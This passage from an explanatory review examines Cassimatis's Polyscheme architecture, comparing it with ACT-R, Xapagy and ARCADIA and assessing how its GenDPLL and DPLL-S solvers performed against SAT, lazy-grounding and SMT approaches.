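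Cassimatis gives no success rate or number of trials for the robot, and he does not report running another system on the same task. The demonstration is good evidence that the specialists could work together on a physical robot, but a simpler program written for this task might have done just as well.

### What the design costs

The loop waits for every specialist's opinion, so it runs only as fast as the slowest specialist. Cassimatis replies that this wastes little time on a machine with one or a few processors, since specialists that are still working can use the idle time. He adds that designers often make specialists answer very quickly, and that waiting prevents inferences from values known to be false. His first argument is weaker for a machine with many processors, where some would have nothing to do. Requiring quick answers also restricts the specialists. A robot about to hit a wall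 can't wait a minute for its planner to answer, so the planner's designer must spread the work over many fixations.

Consulting every specialist also makes each state in a search take considerably longer to explore. Cassimatis accepts this overhead because the specialists can rule out many states that a single algorithm would have to explore. He measured total processor time to see whether exploring fewer states made up for the extra time spent on each one.

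The queue was enough for the systems Cassimatis had built, but he thought his long-term goals would "almost certainly" require a more sophisticated focus manager. A plain queue records the order of propositions but not how important each one is or why it is there. The robot's satisfaction conditions partly remedied this.

Finally, designers have to set up the interactions among specialists by hand. This weakens the case for Polyscheme as a general way to combine algorithms, because anyone who adds a specialist must consider how its requests will compete with those of every other specialist. Cassimatis points to Jacob Beal's 2007 MIT thesis, which gave modules a way to learn their interactions, and says Polyscheme would probably benefit from similar methods.

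### Blackboards, ACT-R and Xapagy

Polyscheme's shared focus resembles a blackboard, a common memory that several modules read and write, except that it holds only one proposition. Each specialist must keep its own record of anything it will need later, as the neural network kept B until C arrived. Cassimatis considers the lack of shared memory the most important difference, because it lets specialists use a much wider range of representations. He also says that blackboard modules generally do not synchronise their work and that blackboards offer no straightforward way to explore alternate worlds.

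ACT-R also has a focus of attention, but Cassimatis says that it does not use this focus to implement algorithms. Its basic step is to choose an action. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, rules compete to determine this choice, and the contents of ACT-R's buffers, its small short-term stores, trigger the competition. Polyscheme's basic step is to judge whether a proposition is true in some world. Cassimatis argues that this makes reasoning algorithms much easier to implement. DPLL, for example, has to suppose that Ann works and explore what would follow, without recording the supposition as fact.

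A more fundamental challenge to Polyscheme is the possibility that one method is enough. *Xapagy* (Bölöni, 2011) presented an architecture for understanding, recalling and inventing stories. It has a single representation and a single reasoning mechanism, "shadowing", which bases predictions on past events that resemble the current ones. Bölöni saw "apparently irreconcilable differences" from Polyscheme's many methods, but also found parallels, such as both systems' use of simulated events. He acknowledged that if Xapagy controlled a robot, it would need a specialised visual module like the one a Polyscheme robot used to locate objects by colour. This supports using separate methods for perception, but it doesn't show that reasoning requires several.

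### Attention after Polyscheme

Paul Bello, a co-author of both papers on adaptive hybrids, later helped develop ARCADIA, an architecture with a similar control cycle. Bridewell and Bello (2015) introduced it in *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture*. ARCADIA broadcasts one item to all its components on every cycle. As in Polyscheme, the components can use any representation, and they exchange information in a common format that assigns each item to a world. But ARCADIA chooses its focus with a central priority list. In the first model, the list put changes to objects first, then new objects, then places to look. Components also put their results in a shared store that the others can read on the next cycle, so information can spread without being in focus.

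ARCADIA is mainly meant to model human attention, including its failures. Bridewell and Bello tested it on change blindness, people's tendency to miss a change that happens during a brief interruption. A ball turned from red to green while the system's view was blocked. ARCADIA did not report the change, because it had not attended to the ball beforehand. It then stored the ball as green, and when the ball turned red again during another interruption, ARCADIA reported the change. A narrow focus slows Polyscheme down, but in ARCADIA it helps explain why people miss things.

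The later work moved further towards psychology and the theory of action. In *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA* (2018), O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello modelled working memory in the complex span task, in which people try to remember items while doing something else. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017), Bello and Bridewell argued that an agent needs to control its attention in order to weigh its actions against norms and stay committed to a goal despite distractions.

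Other AI researchers built successful hybrids of search and learned approximation without a general system for interleaving methods. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go by using search to explore sequences of moves and neural networks to estimate how likely they were to win. The two methods work together closely but have fixed roles, whereas Polyscheme's common functions are meant to let a designer add other methods to the same process. AlphaGo's networks also learned which moves were worth exploring, while Polyscheme's designers had to write the rules for directing attention.

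## What the tests against SAT solvers showed

Cassimatis and his colleagues tested whether Polyscheme hybrids save enough search to make up for their slower steps. They used problems that involved planning a path among moving obstacles and problems that involved working out where objects could be. They also built systems for problems that ordinary SAT solvers cannot handle.

The speed tests used weighted SAT, also called MaxSAT. A weighted problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for breaking it. The solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. To find a short path, for example, a programmer can make "do not pass through walls" a hard clause and attach a small penalty to every move.

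### Planning a path when things move

Robot planners often represent space as a graph of connected places and find the best route with an algorithm such as A*. Cassimatis points out that most of these planners treat the graph as fixed. But a robot that picks up a large object may no longer fit through a door, and some doors close automatically at certain times. SAT can express such changes, but it needs a separate variable for every fact at every moment, such as one for door 17 being open at time 1 and another for it being open at time 2.

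One statement that the door is open from time 3 to time 11 replaces nine statements about single time points, but an ordinary SAT solver needs a variable for every interval that might matter. With 100 time points, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 intervals with distinct end points. Cassimatis puts the number at "tens of thousands", which is too high, but even 4,950 variables for a single door is far more than the 100 needed with one variable per time point.

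Intervals don't shrink the search by themselves either. If a robot must make three moves within 100 time points, it can make them in any three of the 99 steps, so a single route has 156,849 possible timetables. The exact timing usually doesn't matter, but each timetable is a different solution in a grounded problem.

Cassimatis's group built GenDPLL to leave the timing open. It solves problems written in GenSAT ("generative SAT"), a language whose rules can introduce objects, including moments and intervals, that were not in the original problem. GenDPLL assumes values and backtracks like ordinary DPLL, but it uses a rule matcher to work out what follows from each assumption. The matcher compares general rules with the propositions in the current world and creates copies of the rules only as needed.

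One of the planner's rules concerns an object that is in one place at time a and in a non-adjacent place at time b. The object must have been in an adjacent place at some time in between. Imagine a kitchen, a hall and a study in a row, with a robot that starts in the kitchen at time 1 and must be in the study at time 100. GenDPLL could reason as follows:

1. The kitchen and the study are not adjacent, so the matcher creates a new time, t, and infers that the robot is in the hall at t.
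2. It records that t lies between 1 and 100 but gives it no value.
3. If an obstacle blocks the hall from time 3 to time 11, the solver tries a t before 3 and, if that fails, a t after 11.

Two cases replace the 98 possible values of t. If nothing ever blocks the hall, the solver does not have to split the problem.

Each program had to find the shortest path between two points on a two-dimensional grid with moving obstacles. Cassimatis compared GenDPLL with two other solvers, MiniMaxSAT and LazySAT. MiniMaxSAT was a systematic weighted solver based on MiniSAT, which Cassimatis describes as the winner of the 2006 SAT Competition. LazySAT used local search similar to WalkSAT's and created clauses only as needed, although it still required a complete list of objects at the start. Cassimatis measured processor time and averaged ten runs for each number of time points.

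GenDPLL's running time stayed roughly constant as the number of time points grew. It was faster than LazySAT beyond about 5 time points and faster than MiniMaxSAT beyond about 35. Below about 35, MiniMaxSAT was faster because Polyscheme's overhead outweighed its savings. The test favored LazySAT, because timing stopped once LazySAT found a path that broke no hard constraints, even if a shorter one existed.

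The flat curve is expected with this representation, because extending the deadline from 100 to 1,000 changes one bound on t and adds no new cases. If the obstacles also moved ten times as often, the solver would have more cases to consider and would presumably take longer.

Cassimatis concluded that the hybrid could efficiently solve problems that "were not solvable by these or other methods alone". This is too strong, since MiniMaxSAT solved the shorter problems faster. He also did not test planners that treat time as a third dimension of the grid, because he wanted to be able to add constraints unrelated to paths. That is a sensible design goal, but such a planner could have attempted this task, and comparing its running time with the hybrid's would have shown how much the extra generality slowed the hybrid.

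*Efficient Constraint-Satisfaction in Domains with Time* (Bignoli, Cassimatis and Murugesan, 2010) describes a related system that combined a DPLL-like solver and a rule matcher with graphs that compactly stored which times came before others and which objects were identical. The system also added memory retrieval to steer the search towards minimal models, which are explanations that assume no more than they have to. For example, if a cup is on the table in the morning and again at noon, in a minimal model the cup stays there all morning, and nobody takes it away and brings it back.

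Bignoli and colleagues ran two sets of evaluations to measure each component's contribution separately. They found that creating new objects during inference and retrieving memories each brought a significant improvement over pure SAT algorithms. The memory result matters most for the theory of hybrids because retrieval changes where the search goes, while new objects mainly change how the problem is written.

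### Ruling out whole regions

Space causes the same problem as time. A 100×100 grid has 10,000 cells, so if A could be anywhere and B is within 10 cells of it, nearly three million pairs of positions are possible. Programs that reason with diagrams handle such problems more compactly, but they are usually poor at combining spatial facts with other kinds, and Cassimatis says none of them matched the generality, soundness and completeness of SAT solvers.

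Unmesh Kurup and Cassimatis tried to get both advantages with DPLL-S, which adds a diagram to DPLL. *Quantitative Spatial Reasoning for General Intelligence* (2010) describes it as a complete SAT solver. It accepts ordinary clauses and spatial ones, such as Left(b, c) or Near(a, b, 10), which means that a is within ten units of b. One clause can mix the two kinds, as in "a dog on a leash is near the person holding the leash".

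The diagram component stores a "possibility space" for each object, the region where the object could still be. In Cassimatis's example, object C lies at most 10 units from B, while A is over 70 units away from B. DPLL-S can then quickly infer that A is not near C.

To see how, put B at column 10, row 50 of a 100×100 grid, and ask whether A could be within 10 units of C:

- C must lie in a disc of radius 10 around B, which contains 317 cells.
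- Anything within 10 units of C must therefore lie within 20 units of B.
- A must lie more than 70 units from B, which leaves it 2,608 cells on the far side of the grid.

The region within 20 units of B and the region beyond 70 do not overlap, so the answer is no. Checking the positions of A and C one pair at a time would take 826,736 checks. A good SAT solver would not check every pair, but the grounded problem still has to represent all those positions in some form.

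Kurup and Cassimatis (2010), in *Integrating Constraint Satisfaction and Spatial Reasoning*, point out that the geometry of space can reduce computation both by making the problem smaller and by helping a solver choose what to try next and how far to backtrack. An ordinary SAT solver lacks this guidance because, after grounding, "A is in cell 4,001" and "A is in cell 4,002" are two variables with nothing to mark the cells as neighbours.

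Critics had complained that designers tested diagrammatic systems only on problems that suited those systems, so the group generated its test problems at random. MiniMaxSAT was faster on small grids, and DPLL-S was significantly faster on large ones. Performance deteriorated as the distances in the Near constraints grew, because a looser constraint generally allows more arrangements. Random generation only partly answers the critics, because the group still chose the type of problem, and diagrams are well suited to grids with many distance constraints.

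### Problems without a fixed list of objects

The results on what a solver can handle at all depend less on the choice of test problems. For example, if every mammal has a mother and no mammal is its own ancestor, then the existence of one mammal implies an infinite line of ancestors. An ordinary SAT solver can't start on this problem because it needs a complete list of objects, which here would be infinite.

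Murugesan and Cassimatis, in *Parsing PCFG within a General Probabilistic Inference Framework*, distinguish two difficulties here. A single solution may contain infinitely many objects, so a program must find a finite way to describe it. There may also be infinitely many solutions. DPLL is certain to stop on a finite problem because it eventually exhausts the possibilities, but this reasoning doesn't apply when there are infinitely many.

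GenDPLL handles the second difficulty with branch and bound. It keeps the lowest-cost solution found so far and abandons any partial solution whose cost is already higher. This works when adding to a solution can only raise its cost, a condition the group calls "increasing cost". (The printed definition has "lower cost", but the paper's example requires the opposite.) Cassimatis, Murugesan and Bignoli (2009), in *Inference with Relational Theories over Infinite Domains*, proved that GenDPLL can find solutions under many such conditions, even when there are infinitely many solutions with infinitely many unknown objects.

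The main example is grammar. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) lists the ways each type of phrase can break down into smaller parts, with a probability for each. Some grammars allow infinitely many derivations because a phrase can contain another phrase of the same type. Suppose each extra layer has a probability of 0.2 and GenDPLL has already found a parse with a probability of 0.01. Three extra layers have a combined probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so any parse with three or more is less probable than the one already found, and GenDPLL can limit its search to parses with at most two.

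The total cost must also grow without limit as new objects are added. If each new object cost half as much as the one before, the total might never reach the bound and the search could continue forever. Grammars with finitely many rules avoid this problem as long as every extra layer involves a choice with probability below one, because each layer then adds at least a fixed minimum cost.

Specialised parsers could already handle such grammars. GenDPLL adds the ability to reason about grammar and other knowledge together. To make this possible, Murugesan and Cassimatis spelled out rules that a PCFG leaves implicit. For example, each phrase belongs to only one larger phrase, and every phrase must eventually break down into words.

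Murugesan and Cassimatis illustrate the benefit with the sentence "The bug needs a battery." The most common sense of "bug" is an insect, followed by a system error and then a listening device. A parser that used frequency alone would choose the insect. But the program also has background rules that imply neither animals nor abstract things need batteries, so the first two senses lead to a contradiction and the program chooses the listening device. The example shows what the language can express, but they report no accuracy or timing on real text such as newspaper articles.

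A similar claim about logic was made for a database retrieval system built in Polyscheme. The system answered queries that drew on relational databases, production rules, map coordinates and neural networks. It used resolution, a method of proof that combines two clauses by cancelling a statement against its negation. For example, resolution infers "b or c" from "a or b" and "not a or c". The specialists carried out the steps of the proof through forward inference, subgoaling and identity matching, each on its own kind of data.

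Cassimatis says that no earlier approach had given sound and complete answers over such a wide variety of sources. Soundness means that every answer the system gives follows from the information supplied, and completeness means that it can find every answer that follows. Neither guarantees that the information is right. If a neural network mistakes a lorry for a tank, the system can reason correctly from that mistake and still give a false answer.

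### Where the speed came from

GenDPLL and DPLL-S ran on Polyscheme's shared focus of attention, and they also represented the problem more compactly than the solvers they were tested against. MiniMaxSAT was given a grounded problem in which every moment or location was separate, so the speed-up may have come entirely from the representation. To test this, the group would have had to run the same rules about intervals and regions in an ordinary program without a shared focus.

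Better encodings can change such comparisons considerably, even within SAT. Researchers later found a way to translate problems about the order and overlap of time intervals into SAT so that a solver can refute any inconsistent problem at least as efficiently as specialised search. On some families of problems, the solver takes polynomial time while specialised search needs exponential time.

Cassimatis largely accepts that representation matters. He attributes the path-planning gain to "the new problem formulation Polyscheme enables", and he argues from the lower processor times that this formulation saves more time than the overhead adds. This is a fair defence of the complete system. But Murugesan and Cassimatis explain GenDPLL as a branch-and-bound algorithm without appealing to a shared focus, which suggests that a programmer could build it without one. Even the gain from memory retrieval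 supports combining methods more than this particular way of combining them, because an ordinary solver could also use a memory as a hint about which value to try first.

Research on lazy grounding gives further reason to credit the representation. *Volt*, by Mangal, Zhang and colleagues, describes a loop that several groups had arrived at in different forms. A program grounds a few clauses, solves that small problem, checks which general rules the solution breaks, grounds those cases and tries again. For one Java program of 119,000 lines, full grounding would have produced up to 8.5 × 10³⁵ clauses. Four of the six solvers tested grounded only about 10 million and finished in roughly two hours.

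The method also has limits, since none of the six solvers could finish the two largest programs, but it achieved a very large reduction with off-the-shelf solvers and no cognitive architecture. Cassimatis wrote that he compared his system with LazySAT because it was the only weighted solver that created constraints lazily. He seems to have overlooked an obvious competitor, cutting plane inference, which dates from 2008 and is one of the methods that Mangal and colleagues cover.

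Cassimatis did not claim that the speed gains changed the complexity class of the problems, so the worst cases remain as hard as before. He also did not claim to have got around the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. He compared his work to local search and clause learning, which had made SAT solvers practical for many new problems without making SAT easy in general. He acknowledged that the gains were specific to reasoning about space and time, because the specialised methods he had added dealt with those subjects.

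### SAT modulo theories

By 2010, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) was already a standard way to join a SAT solver to specialised reasoners. An SMT solver checks whether a formula can be true given the rules of some subject, such as arithmetic. Kurup and Cassimatis listed SMT as a keyword of their paper on constraint satisfaction and spatial reasoning, and the general approach of DPLL-S is similar.

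An SMT solver treats each specialised statement as a single yes-or-no variable. Suppose p stands for "A is more than 70 units from B", q for "C is within 10 units of B" and r for "A is within 10 units of C". The work then goes back and forth:

1. The SAT solver, which has no knowledge of distance, proposes that p, q and r are all true.
2. A theory solver for geometry checks the three statements and finds that they can't hold together.
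3. It returns a new clause: not p, or not q, or not r.
4. The SAT solver adds the clause and looks for another assignment.

With an SMT solver, one clause replaces the 826,736 checks on pairs of positions. Time is just as easy to handle, because the unknown moment t can be an ordinary number with a lower and an upper bound, whether there are 35 time points or 35,000. Comparing GenDPLL with an SMT solver would therefore have been much more informative than comparing it with a solver that works on a grounded problem.

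Researchers have since extended this approach to problems with penalties. In *A Modular Approach to MaxSAT Modulo Theories*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues combined an SMT solver and a MaxSAT solver that repeatedly exchange information. The SMT solver supplies clauses like the one about A, B and C, and the MaxSAT solver uses them to improve its estimate of which soft clauses can be satisfied together. The method works with any theory, so a designer can replace geometry with arithmetic without rewriting the rest.

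Masina and Sebastiani (2026) describe a general strategy for finding the best solution instead of any solution. The program calls an SMT solver repeatedly, each time narrowing the range allowed for the quantity to be minimised. For a robot, it might find a path of 20 moves, then search for one with fewer than 20, and continue until no shorter path exists. Each call can reuse work from the previous ones.

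Planning research has moved in the same direction. *Temporal Planning via Interval Logic Satisfiability for Autonomous Systems* (Ramirez, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that reasons directly about intervals and finds the plan with constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Other planners give an SMT solver general templates for actions, so the size of the problem depends on how many actions the plan contains rather than how many the robot could take. This is the same reduction in problem size that GenDPLL was designed for, but these planners achieve it without Polyscheme.

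Some solvers also let users attach their own code, called a custom propagator, to the search. The solver passes truth values to this code as it assigns them, and the code can return a consequence or a new clause. A Polyscheme specialist does something very similar when it receives a truth value through Store and queues a conclusion through ModifyFM. The main difference is that a propagator assists a SAT solver, which runs the search, while any Polyscheme specialist can redirect the whole system.

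Creating new objects remains harder for SMT solvers, which work best on formulas that already name every object. A programmer who wants to plan a route may therefore have to decide in advance how many stops it can have. One recent grounding tool for SMT can turn some, but not all, rules about infinite domains into equivalent finite formulas. GenDPLL can add stops as it searches, and under increasing cost it can still guarantee finding the best route.
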